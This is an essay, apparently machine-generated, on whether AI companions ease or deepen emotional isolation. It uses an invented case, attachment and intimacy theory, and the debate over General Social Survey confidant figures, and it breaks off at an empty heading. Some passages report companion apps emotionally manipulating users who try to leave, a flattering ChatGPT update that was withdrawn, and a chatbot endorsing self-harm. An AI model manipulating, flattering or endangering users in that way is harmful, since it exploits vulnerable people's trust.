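# Contacts and Confidants: Measuring Whether AI Companions Ease or Deepen Emotional Isolation

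## Contacts, confidants and AI companions

Emotional isolation is the state of having no one to confide in. It is easy to miss because it can affect people who see many others. Ruth, an invented example, is 57 and runs the office of a secondary school. She has choir on Tuesdays, a walking group on Saturdays and lunch with colleagues most workdays, and cousins, neighbours and parents of pupils message her all evening. On a Thursday a doctor tells her that the lump in her breast is probably cancer. In the car park she scrolls through the names on her phone, imagines what each person would say, and puts the phone away without calling anyone. On Saturday's walk she talks about somebody's new kitchen and doesn't mention the lump.

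A contact is a person one sees or exchanges messages with, however shallow the exchange. A confidant is a person to whom one can tell private or troubling things. Everyone on Ruth's phone is a contact, but none of them is a confidant. Social isolation is having few contacts, and anyone with access to Ruth's calendar could rule it out by counting hers. Many studies have examined its effects on health, and *Social Isolation and Mortality in Older Adults in Sweden* cites some that found them comparable to those of drinking and smoking. Emotional isolation is having no confidant, however many contacts one has. Finding out whether Ruth is emotionally isolated would require asking her, because her calendar doesn't show whom she can confide in.

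*Emotional isolation* (Helgason, 2001) examined how far men with prostate cancer confided their worries, and whether having no one to confide in affected their well-being. When Karolinska Institutet (2008), the Swedish medical university, announced later work on the partners of men with cancer, Helgason described the emotionally isolated as people who "lack deep, emotional contacts". Other writers use "emotional isolation" to mean a feeling of being cut off, which has to be measured with a different question.

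Perlman and Peplau (1984), in *Loneliness Research*, define loneliness as the unpleasant experience of having a network of relationships that falls seriously short, in quality or quantity, of what the person needs or wants. Those needs and wants can change while the network stays the same. Ruth had the same acquaintances and no confidant on both the Wednesday and the Friday, but she may not have been lonely on the Wednesday, because she had nothing she badly needed to tell. Perlman and Peplau also note that old people who have been isolated all their lives report less loneliness than old people who once had more ties. They leave open whether missing relationships damage mental health even in people who do not notice the lack. If they do, a fall in loneliness would not be enough to show that someone is better off.

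In *Loneliness: The Experience of Emotional and Social Isolation* (1973), the sociologist Robert Weiss divided loneliness into two kinds. As The Social Science Encyclopedia's *Loneliness* (1985) summarizes them, emotional loneliness comes from lacking an intimate relationship with one special person, such as a spouse or a parent, and social loneliness comes from lacking friends or a sense of belonging to a community. Weiss thought emotional loneliness was more acutely painful, and described social loneliness as a mixture of feeling rejected and being bored. A decade later, Perlman and Peplau could point to little research that tested the distinction, though one study fitted it. Weiss's emotional loneliness is also easy to confuse with emotional isolation. A widower who tells his sister everything has a confidant but may still be lonely for his wife, while Ruth had no confidant on the Wednesday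 but perhaps didn't feel lonely.

### Four positions

A person can have many or few contacts, with or without a confidant.

| | With a confidant | Without a confidant |
|---|---|---|
| Many contacts | A nurse with a busy ward, a football team and an old friend who knows about her debts | Ruth |
| Few contacts | A retired man who sees almost nobody but tells his brother everything on the phone each Sunday | A man who has moved to a new city for work and speaks only to cashiers |

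The grid simplifies real lives. "Many" has no natural threshold, and a person may be able to talk to a brother about money but to nobody about sex. Still, the grid shows that counting conversations can separate the top row from the bottom, but not the left column from the right. By that count the retired man is worse off than Ruth, though most people would rather be in his place on the night of the diagnosis.

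If Ruth opens ChatGPT that evening and spends an hour typing about what the doctor told her, she is in a sense confiding. Psychologists call this self-disclosure, which means telling another party private thoughts, feelings or experiences. But a confidant is by definition a person, so Ruth still has many contacts and no confidant. It matters more whether the chat leads her to confide in someone. She may find the words she needs and then phone her sister, who would become her confidant, or she may feel that she has now told someone and never phone. If the man in the new city chats with a bot for three hours a day, he has more conversation than Ruth does, but the same contacts and confidants as before. This definition leaves open whether software can do part of what a confidant does, but a long chat log is not enough to show that it can.

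### What AI companions are and who uses them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for friendship, romance or emotional support, or one that someone regularly uses for those purposes. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media's report on American teenagers, lists CHAI, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika among the purpose-built companions. It says that such platforms may present themselves as "virtual friends, confidants, and even therapists", so they may be advertising the confidant that Ruth lacks.

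Most of this activity probably happens on general assistants built for answering questions and drafting emails. The best recent American figures come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Among adults who had turned to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% Google's Gemini, against 8% for Character.AI. Those shares cover use for any purpose, so they do not show which program people confided in. In Britain, GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* put the use of bots designed as friends or romantic partners at only 5%. It therefore makes sense to define companionship use as talking to any chatbot, including a general assistant, for company or emotional support.

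In each of two large surveys, about a third of respondents had used AI for company or support. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 people. It found that 33% had used AI for company, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

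Estimates of how many people turn to AI for companionship depend heavily on what the survey asks. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported that the Pew Research Center found 12% of American teenagers used AI for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Part of the gap with Gallup's figures may reflect national differences, since Gallup found young people in the United States, Canada and Britain the least interested in AI overall. But much of it comes from how surveys define use. The Imagining the Digital Future Center classifies 27% of American adults online as AI companion users, including people who use AI to amuse themselves. Only 20% of that group, or about 5% of adults online, had turned to AI for companionship when lonely.

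Companionship appears to be an even smaller part of AI use when measured by messages instead of people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection took up 1.9% of messages. This is compatible with the surveys, because a person who asks ChatGPT for fifty recipes and writes once about a tumour has used it for companionship, but in only a small share of their messages.

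The surveys allow some inferences about which of the four positions these users come from. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% had an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have had such a friend. Companion users without one are therefore a minority among the young, at least in these countries. AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) reported that around 40% of young people in England turn to AI for advice, support or company. One in ten of those, or about 4% of all the young people polled, say that they have no one else to talk to. Nearly twice as many gave as a reason that talking to a chatbot was easier than talking to a person.

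Even in a strong friendship, there may be things a person can't say. The evidence here is more suggestive than solid. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports on an 11-country study by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey of American adults, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. One of them talked to it about depression and explained, "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry". Ruth is in much the same position. The 39% as a whole are harder to classify, because plenty of people with a trusted friend also keep one or two things from that friend, and asking a chatbot about an embarrassing rash doesn't make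 someone emotionally isolated.

### The claim of relief, and two hypotheses

Technology companies have presented chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that most people want more social connection than they have and that chatbots could help (Osmonbekov, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026). The argument has some force, since a chatbot is available when friends are asleep and costs little. Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and reported less loneliness. But "connection" can mean having more people to talk to or having someone to confide in, and a chatbot could supply plenty of conversation without bringing its user any closer to having a confidant.

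There are two competing hypotheses about how chatbot use affects the user's human relationships. Compensation means that people use a chatbot to fill a need that their relationships leave unmet. On this view, Ruth's hour with ChatGPT does not reduce what she shares with other people, because she was not going to tell her choir. Displacement means that chatbot use causes a fall in human contact or in human confiding. These are separate losses, and a fall in confiding is harder to see, because Ruth could keep every appointment in her calendar and still stop phoning her sister to confide in her. Florence Enock of the Oxford Internet Institute, who led a 2026 survey of chatbot use in Britain, says further research is needed on when such conversations complement other support and when they risk replacing important human relationships.

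Both hypotheses can also be true of the same person. Someone may start talking to a chatbot because they have no confidant, then stop looking for one because the chatbot helps a little. A correlation alone is therefore weak evidence for either hypothesis. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness had led young people to chatbots, chatbots had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both.

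Some study designs give better evidence of whether chatbot use changes loneliness. In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions several times, often months apart. They can see whether loneliness or chatbot use rose first, though a third factor may still have caused both. In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who uses the chatbot, so any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the chatbot. Researchers often report the size of such an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. A fall in loneliness of 0.1 SD is small and would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile.

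Two trials from 2026 give some support to displacement. In a French trial of 12,365 adults, half had personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days while the rest carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that the chatbot users enjoyed the conversations but grew lonelier than the comparison group, ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that talking to a chatbot may in some cases prolong brooding and make a person less inclined to go out or call somebody, though the trial did not establish this.

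Zhao and colleagues did the opposite and had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, a small effect if in SD units), and those who took it met more people in person. This is awkward for both hypotheses in their usual form because 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. They had not gone to it for company, so there was little to compensate for, and whatever human contact it had displaced was mostly routine. During the break, people went back to asking colleagues things like how to fix a spreadsheet, which is a form of contact, though a shallow one.

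## What a confidant provides and whether a chatbot can provide it

Robert Weiss studied two groups in which having plenty of one kind of relationship did not make up for lacking another. Single parents who joined a club for people in their position made friends there but were still lonely. Wives who had moved to the Boston area with their husbands had good marriages but badly missed having friends. These findings led Weiss to give up the idea he had started from in the 1960s, which he called the "fund of sociability". It held that people need a certain amount of company and can get it from a few close relationships or from many loose ones.

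Weiss concluded that different relationships supply different things, which he called provisions, and Peplau lists his final six. Attachment is the security that comes from closeness to one particular person. Social integration is belonging to a group of people with shared concerns, such as Ruth's choir. Reliable alliance is being able to count on help whatever happens, usually from family. The other three are guidance, reassurance of one's worth and the chance to look after someone else. Weiss thought that no single relationship could supply all six, and that loneliness is "caused not by being alone but by being without some definite needed relationship". Joining a second choir, for example, would not give Ruth anyone to tell about the lump.

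Peplau wanted a good list of this kind but thought most existing lists rested on intuition and common sense. She also suspected that some gaps cause no loneliness, since a person who can't get a lift to the airport may be frustrated rather than lonely. The six headings are therefore less secure than Weiss's main claim that one kind of relationship can't replace another.

Studying widowed people can test that claim, because they have lost one relationship but often keep their friends. *The Role of Loneliness and Social Support in Adjustment to Loss* (Stroebe, Stroebe, Abakoumkin and Schut, 1996) compared 60 recently widowed men and women with 60 similar married people. If support from friends cushions the loss, it should help the widowed more than the married. If Weiss is right, it should help both groups about equally and do little for the emotional loneliness of the widowed. The results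 fitted Weiss's prediction. People with more support were better off whether or not they had lost a spouse. Support was associated with less social loneliness, while losing a spouse was associated with more emotional loneliness.

A sample of 120 could easily miss a modest cushioning effect, and cheerful people may attract more support. A newer study, *Emotional vs. social loneliness and prolonged grief*, followed people for four years after the death of a spouse. It linked prolonged grief strongly to emotional loneliness but not to social loneliness, though it relied on single-question measures. Both studies support Weiss's distinction, but neither is quite about emotional isolation, since a widow may or may not have other confidants.

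If a chatbot is like a friendly acquaintance to Ruth, hours of chat give her more of something she already has. If she becomes attached to it, we can't tell from Weiss's theory whether it fills the gap, because he was writing about people. Chatbots are already good at guidance, but if Ruth relies on one for it, she may talk to her colleagues less. When she asks a colleague for help, as people did during the break from AI that Zhao and colleagues arranged, the colleague also has a chance to ask how she is.

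### How telling someone creates closeness

Weiss's list doesn't explain how a contact becomes a confidant. The psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed an explanation in 1988, and *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) described and tested it. Suppose Ruth does phone her sister.

1. Ruth discloses something. It may be a fact ("I have a biopsy on Monday") or a feeling ("I'm terrified"), and Reis and Shaver expected feelings to create more closeness.
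2. Her sister responds, perhaps with a question, a change in her voice or a fear of her own.
3. Ruth interprets the response. She will feel close to her sister if she believes that her sister has understood her, accepts her and cares about her.
4. Over many such conversations, Ruth forms a general view of how close the relationship is.

The third step matters most in this model. Ruth's sister may do her best and still leave her feeling misunderstood, and a person who expects rejection may take a kind reply as pity.

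To test the model, Laurenceau and colleagues asked American students to spend a week filling in a form after every interaction that lasted ten minutes or more. Their first study analysed 1,494 one-to-one interactions from 69 students, who rated how much each side had disclosed, how accepted they had felt and how much intimacy they had experienced. Students reported more intimacy when either side disclosed more, and feeling accepted accounted for part of the link. In a second study, which lasted two weeks, disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. This is good evidence that disclosure, acceptance and intimacy occur together, but weaker evidence about which comes first, because students rated all three at the same moment and a warm mood might have raised every rating.

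The model does not rule out a chatbot. If closeness depends on the speaker's interpretation, a chatbot that reliably seems understanding could produce it, and experiments have found that chatbots can make people feel heard. But the model describes only how a feeling of intimacy arises, and whether Ruth has a confidant also depends on what the other party will do after the conversation.

### Safe haven and secure base

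Attachment theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. People under stress seek out an attachment figure, someone they regard as reliable and protective. That person serves as a safe haven when they provide comfort in distress, and as a secure base when their support gives someone the confidence to do difficult things. A toddler uses her father as a safe haven when she runs to him after a dog barks, and as a secure base when his presence on a nearby bench gives her the confidence to cross the playground.

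De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that users of AI companions show both patterns, along with a wish to stay close to the chatbot and distress at losing it. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users, though, ranked the assistant below every human relationship they were asked about. Since most companionship use probably happens on general assistants, the Replika users may be an unusual minority.

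The evidence is also stronger that chatbots can provide a safe haven than a secure base. Several studies report that people feel less lonely after a chat, but De Freitas concedes that the evidence for wider benefits is tentative. The secure base matters more for Ruth, because although an hour with ChatGPT may calm her, she then needs the courage to call her sister.

### Nine things a confidant does

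These theories, with some common sense, suggest a list of what a good confidant does.

| What a confidant does | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Listens | Intimacy begins when someone discloses something |
| Understands | The speaker has to feel understood, accepted and cared for |
| Remembers | Closeness builds up over many conversations |
| Keeps secrets | Few people disclose what they expect to hear repeated |
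| Discloses in return | In the students' diaries, disclosure by the other person went with more intimacy |
| Can be helped in turn | Weiss thought people need someone to look after |
| Can act in the world | Reliable alliance means practical help |
| Can disagree | Guidance is worth little from someone who always agrees |
| Chooses to stay | An attachment figure has to be there next time |

A confidant doesn't have to do all nine. A priest may disclose nothing about himself, and a friend abroad can't drive anyone to hospital. Still, the more of these things a chatbot can do, the stronger the case that it can serve as a confidant.

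Chatbots do best at listening. De Freitas compares AI companions with humans on seven features and finds humans weaker on two: constant availability and freedom from judgement. Both would matter to Ruth, who put her phone away because she imagined what each person would say. Scientific American describes posts by early Replika users who rated the chatbot above real friends because it listened without judging.

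Understanding is harder to assess. The same article reports that Replika told a user who asked about self-harm to go ahead. That software was far weaker than today's, but De Freitas also cites audits in which companion apps often responded badly to serious mental health problems. Even if a chatbot's replies were perfect, its acceptance would mean less than that of someone who might have withheld it. If Ruth admits to her blunt sister that she skipped three screenings, and her sister is kind about it, Ruth learns that her sister still accepts her. A chatbot would be kind to almost anyone. But a person too ashamed to tell anybody gets no acceptance, so a chatbot may be the right listener to start with.

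Many current chatbots can carry information from one conversation to the next, and they may recall details better than a friend does. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts* (2025) describes a video, with 2.3 million views, in which a girl asks ChatGPT what it knows about her that nobody else does. But a chatbot's information about its user comes mostly from what the user has typed. Ruth's sister remembers how their mother behaved when she was ill, and can tell from Ruth's voice that Ruth is behaving the same way.

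Whether a chatbot can keep Ruth's secret depends on whom she wants to keep it from. It won't mention the lump to the altos, which is an advantage over most of her contacts. But a company holds a written record of the conversation, which hackers might steal or a court might demand. Chesterman, in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, points out that companions invite people to disclose fears and vulnerabilities in a setting that may feel more like friendship than software. People may therefore be less guarded than they would be when filling in a form.

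A chatbot can offer a confession of its own, but the confession is fiction because the chatbot has no childhood or marriage to talk about. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that people who were more willing to share sensitive information with companions tended to have lower well-being, the reverse of the usual pattern between humans. The researchers suspect that the lack of real disclosure in return is one cause. It is at least as plausible that unhappy people have more to disclose and fewer people to tell. Many people also confide in therapists who disclose nothing personal in return.

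Users can look after a chatbot in a sense, because some chatbots act as if they need care. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who stays may feel needed, which is part of what Weiss had in mind. But unless the software has interests, which remains an open question, the user's care doesn't benefit anyone. De Freitas suspects that such care may also use up concern that users would otherwise give to people.

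A chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer could now find Ruth a specialist, book the appointment and draft the email to her head teacher. It can't sit beside her in the waiting room, and it is unlikely to notice that she has missed choir two weeks running. A human confidant can also bring in other people. De Freitas suggests this as a possible reason why, in one study, texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did.

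Chatbots are weak at disagreeing, partly for commercial reasons. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a motive to make its chatbot agreeable, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that modern AI increasingly behaves as if it were seeking a relationship. Still, this looks like the easiest weakness on the list to fix. Friends flatter too, often to protect the friendship. A chatbot would have no friendship to protect, and a developer could train it to tell Ruth that she should stop putting off the biopsy.

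Of a chatbot's shortcomings as a confidant, its inability to choose to stay may be the hardest to fix. A friend who keeps turning up could be somewhere else, so turning up is evidence that she cares. A chatbot can't choose to leave, so its availability isn't evidence of care. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the relationship's lack of a natural endpoint as a potential harm, and also warns that a company can shut the product down. However, people also rely on parents and siblings who never exactly chose them. For someone whose friends have repeatedly let her down, a dependable product might be the safer choice for the next month, though not necessarily for the next twenty years.

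### Reciprocity and being known

Some philosophers would say that this scoring misses the point because friendship must be mutual. Aristotle observed that nobody calls a fondness for wine friendship, since wine can't return the goodwill and it would be absurd to wish it well for its own sake. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) similarly argues that companion products promise intimacy while their structure rules out a genuinely reciprocal relationship. The legal scholar Tan Seow Hon goes further in a commentary that SMU (2025) summarizes, warning that such comforting illusions could erode people's capacity for love and community.

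In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom recalls a paper he wrote with three colleagues, which argued that AI might in some ways be better company than many real people. On this view, it is callous to deny a lonely person comfort because it comes from a machine. But loneliness, like hunger, pushes people to do something about it, and Bloom worries that a chatbot might weaken that push without meeting the need.

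A variation on Ruth's case helps separate being known from feeling known. Suppose she texts her sister about the diagnosis and gets thoughtful replies for a week, then discovers that her sister had set up an automatic responder and never read her messages. The comfort was real, but Ruth had wanted her sister to know, and she would probably conclude that she had not told her after all.

Ruth's dismay comes partly from the deception, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT knows that no person is reading. Even so, experiments find that people value the same reply less when they think AI wrote it. This suggests that a chatbot can provide valuable relief, advice and a place to rehearse. Being known by someone who cares how things turn out is also valuable, but current chatbots probably don't provide it.

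### Who gains and who loses

Chatbots may do part of what a confidant does for some people but not for others. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in September 2026, that the benefits go mainly to people who already have support. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) gives the steps of the argument. People with strong families and friendships tend to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. People who are isolated, or who can't easily get mental health care, are more likely to use them as a substitute. Substitution leaves them with less practice at dealing with people, so their social skills decline and human company becomes even harder. Weak regulation then removes a protection that might have caught the problem.

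Early research on internet use found a similar "rich-get-richer" pattern. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues found small increases in loneliness among new internet users. A 2002 follow-up found that most of the harm in the original households had faded. In a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. SmarterArticles adds that a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to other people.

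One counterargument is that people with the least companionship have the most to gain from a chatbot. A man who speaks only to cashiers gives up no human conversation by chatting with one in the evening, and an hour of decent company should be worth more to him than to someone with a busy social life. Writing to a chatbot might also give people practice at putting their feelings into words. The harm in Kraut's first sample also faded, so early results may not be permanent.

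The first half of the inequality argument is stronger than the second. In a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users described by SmarterArticles, people with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the service. The claim about declining skills is still a conjecture, since the paper is a framework and its authors do not say that it settles cause and effect.

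Researchers who ranked people by network size would count Ruth as socially rich, because she has plenty of contacts, and would expect her to use ChatGPT as a supplement. But she would be using it as a substitute for a confidant. If confidants matter more than contacts here, the people at risk include many who look well connected.

### What each theory predicts

Weiss's theory implies that an experiment should measure emotional and social loneliness separately. Social loneliness should barely change, because a chatbot is not a group. If a chatbot works like one more acquaintance, a month of daily conversation should also leave emotional loneliness roughly unchanged, even if people enjoy the chats. A lasting fall in emotional loneliness among people with no confidant would mean either that software can supply attachment or that Weiss's provisions are less separate than he thought.

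Reis and Shaver's model predicts that closeness depends more on the kind of reply than on the amount of conversation. If two groups chat for the same length of time, the group with the more understanding chatbot should feel closer to it, and people who discuss their fears should feel closer than people who discuss their schedules. Telling users that a reply came from AI should reduce closeness to the extent that it makes the reply seem less caring. If a cold, inattentive chatbot increased closeness just as much, that would be evidence against the model.

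Attachment theory predicts different effects in the hour after a chat and in the following weeks. A safe haven should bring quick relief, especially to people who have just had bad news. A secure base should make people more willing to do hard things, such as phoning a sister, and a study that measures mood only at the end of a session can't detect that effect. De Freitas adds two predictions about caregiving. A chatbot's guilt-inducing farewells should keep people chatting longer if they are already attached to it, and people who feel responsible for the chatbot should withdraw more from human company, even allowing for how much comfort they get from it.

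If the inequality argument is right, the same chatbot, given out at random, will help people with strong ties and help others less, or harm them. The gap should widen over months if social skills decline. An average effect near zero could hide gains for one group and losses for another. To detect these, experimenters would need to ask participants at the start whether they have a confidant as well as how many people they see.

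## Population surveys of people with contacts but no confidant

A survey has to ask about confidants as well as contacts to find out how common Ruth's position is. The best-known attempt is a question in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey that interviews American adults face to face. In 1985 and 2004, interviewers asked people to name those with whom they had discussed matters important to them over the past six months. Respondents gave first names or initials, and if they named fewer than five people, the interviewer asked, "Anyone else?" The interviewer then asked about each person's sex, race, age and education, and how the respondent knew them.

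In *Social Isolation in America*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006) compared the number of confidants Americans named in 1985 and 2004. The average fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the most common answer fell from three to none. The share who named nobody rose from 10.0% to 24.6%. People lost more confidants outside the family than inside it. The researchers warned that the data might overstate the number of isolated people, but the raw percentages got most of the public attention.

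The estimate that a quarter of Americans have no one to confide in is probably wrong. Its accuracy matters because, if it were right, AI companions would be arriving in a country with an enormous unmet need for confidants.

### The case against the 2004 figure

In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009), Fischer argued that the rise was almost certainly produced by how the survey worked, not by a change in how Americans lived. After he raised his doubts, the organization that runs the GSS found that it had counted 41 people as naming nobody when it should have treated their answers as missing. Correcting this changed the estimates to 8.1% for 1985 and 22.6% for 2004, which still left most of the rise to explain.

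Answers to other questions in the same survey had barely changed. In the mid-1980s, 10% of people never spent a social evening with friends from outside their neighbourhood, compared with 9% around 2004. When asked whom they would turn to first if they felt a bit down and wanted to talk, 2% said no one in 1986 and 4% did in 2002.

The comparison that most weakens the 2004 figure of 23% with no confidant is with a 2002 survey. Interviewers asked people how many friends and relatives they kept in touch with, leaving out colleagues and family at home, and how many of those they felt close enough to for discussing personal or important problems. Only 5% had nobody, even though the question excluded husbands and wives. The true figure is unlikely to have risen from 5% to 23% in two years.

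Fischer also looked at who had named nobody and found people one would expect to have plenty of confidants. Among those who belonged to four or more kinds of organization, the share naming nobody rose from 2.8% in 1987 to 14.9% in 2004. Of the 88 people in the 2004 survey who were married, had postgraduate degrees and struck the interviewer as friendly, 18% named nobody. All 102 such people in the two 1980s surveys had given at least one name. A social change could have cut off educated, married, friendly people in particular, but nobody has suggested a convincing one.

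Having contacts does not prove that someone has a confidant, which weakens one of Fischer's arguments. Of the people who named nobody in 2004, 80% said in the same interview that they kept in contact with at least three friends or relatives outside work and home. Fischer treats this as a sign that their blank lists were wrong, but Ruth could truthfully give both answers, since she keeps up with dozens of people and confides in none. He also estimates that only about 12% of those who named nobody truly lacked someone outside work and home who was close enough to discuss personal problems with. That estimate assumes that they resembled other people with the same number of contacts, which is the point in question.

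To show how an error could have produced the 2004 results, Fischer took the answers from 1985 and changed a random 20% of them to zero. This left 27% of people naming no confidants, close to the 25% in the unweighted 2004 data. The rest of the pattern fitted less well, with 15% of people naming five confidants in his simulation but only 7% in the 2004 survey.

### The reply

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and Marginals*, agreed that the 2004 data contained too many zeros, as they had told the GSS when the data first came in. But they denied that the excess accounted for the whole change.

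Their argument starts from a model in which people gain and lose confidants one at a time, at steady average rates. The number each person has at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. If the average is *m*, the share of people with none should be *e*^(−*m*). For an average of 2.08, this is about 12%, or half of the 24.6% in the original article. The full model also lets the average vary with things like age and education, and adds a separate chance that an interview yields a zero for some other reason, such as a tired respondent.

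By this method, 42 of the 136 zeros in 1985 and 208 of the 356 in 2004 were surplus. Removing them left about 6% of Americans without a confidant in 1985 and 10% in 2004, a rise of roughly 70% but only four percentage points. McPherson and colleagues also pointed out that the average number of confidants fell even without the zeros from either year. Fischer's random error could not have caused this, because it only turned some people's lists into blanks and did not shorten the rest.

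This answers the simulation well but not the wider worry, because a bored respondent who names two people instead of four also lowers the average without losing a friend. The 6% and 10% also depend on the Poisson formula. If some people find it hard to trust anybody for reasons the model doesn't include, there would be more real zeros than the formula allows, and the model would discard some of them as errors. McPherson and colleagues conceded that stressing the raw averages and percentages in 2006 had been a poor strategy.

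### Interviewers, clubs and a presidential debate

The 2004 interview could have shortened people's lists by asking about important matters just after a long set of questions about clubs and other organizations. Members might have to give an organization's address and telephone number, along with the name and number of one of its leaders. They may have learned that every name they gave would bring more questions. Yet Fischer found that people who belonged to no organization, and so were not asked for these details, had also become about four times as likely to name nobody. The GSS tested the effect of question order in 2010. *Important Matters in Political Context* (Lee and Bearman, 2017) reports that, in one analysis of the test, the order changed how many names people gave but not whether they gave any.

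Interviewers have a reason to prefer short lists, because a respondent who names nobody saves them a page of questions. Marsden studied this problem in *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator* (2001), before the disputed 2004 survey. In 2013 Paik and Sanchagrin proposed that some interviewers in that survey had recorded too many isolated people. Lee and Bearman accept that some did, but think it very unlikely that these interviewers caused the main result. Even so, a blank list may result from how the interviewer recorded the answers, which makes it harder to treat as a fact about the respondent's life.

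Lee and Bearman's explanation is the presidential election. The GSS had asked its question in spring in 1985 and 1987, but the 2004 interviews ran from August to early January. People talk to fewer others about politics than about things in general, so if "important matters" made respondents think of Bush and Kerry, they would have given fewer names. The lists did get shorter around the first presidential debate on September 30 and recovered in the following weeks, and the dip was sharper among people who were very interested in politics. In a separate experiment in 2006, people asked about politics named 2.14 people on average, while those asked about important matters named 2.74, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

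The election explains the dip better than the long decline. In Lee and Bearman's models that account for surplus zeros, people with a party leaning named about as many confidants in 2004 as in the summer of 2010, when there was no presidential campaign. In both years they named fewer than in 1985. Their lists may have become shorter because of a lasting change, either in American life or in how the GSS conducts interviews.

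By 2010 the share of people who named nobody was down to 13%. The near-tripling of isolation therefore probably never happened, though a rise of a few percentage points since 1985 is quite possible. Records of how people spend their days can't settle the matter, because they show whether people had contact with others but not whether they confided in anyone. Roth (2024), in *Social Isolation in America?*, used them to estimate how many Americans went a whole day without social contact, and found no clear increase in the 2000s and 2010s before a jump during the pandemic.

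### People one could tell and people one has told

In a newer American survey, *Social Connection in America*, Holt-Lunstad, Bruss and colleagues (2025) asked about confidants more directly. They asked adults how many close relationships they had, meaning people they feel at ease with and "can talk to about private matters". Only 4% had none. Comparing this with the older results shows how much the wording of the question affects the answers.

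| Whom the survey asked about | Year | Share with no one | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with whom one discussed important matters in the past six months | 1985 | 10% | Lee and Bearman |
| The same | 2004 | 22% | Lee and Bearman |
| The same | 2010 | 13% | Lee and Bearman |
| The same, but mentioning the possibility that one had not done this with anyone | 2006 | 28% | Lee and Bearman |
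| The person one would turn to first when feeling down | 2002 | 4% | Fischer |
| Friends and relatives close enough for discussing personal problems, outside work and home | 2002 | 5% | Fischer |
| Anybody to confide in | 2006 | 3% | Fischer |
| People one can talk to about private matters | 2025 | 4% | Holt-Lunstad and colleagues |

Between 3% and 5% of people report having no one when a survey asks whom they *could* tell, but the figure is at least twice as high and varies widely when it asks whom they *did* talk to. The striking 28% figure comes from the 2006 experiment, from the group that researchers asked about important matters rather than politics. That survey took place by telephone and differed from the GSS in other ways, but its wording also made "nobody" an easy and acceptable answer, and most people would rather not tell a stranger that they have nobody unless the stranger suggests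 it first.

Some of the gap between "could" and "did" is probably real. On the Wednesday before her diagnosis, Ruth might have told an interviewer that she could talk to her sister about private matters, though she had never had to try. The "could" question counts such untested hopes as confidants. The "did" question can miss real confidants, since a man with a devoted brother may have had nothing to tell him in an uneventful year. A confidant is someone you *can* tell things, so the "could" question is closer to the definition, and 4% is the best recent estimate for American adults. It is more likely to be too low than too high.

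Around ten million American adults, or 4%, have no confidant. Some of them, unlike Ruth, also have few contacts, so on this evidence people with many contacts and no confidant make up at most 4% of adults at any given time. Having few contacts is far more common than having no confidant. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found that 40% of adults had five or fewer acquaintances.

A much larger group has a confidant but not enough support. In the same survey, 44% said that they got the social and emotional support they needed only sometimes, rarely or never. Most of them must have somebody they can talk to about private matters, but that person may live abroad, be exhausted by small children or give the same advice whatever the problem.

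### Friends, support and partners

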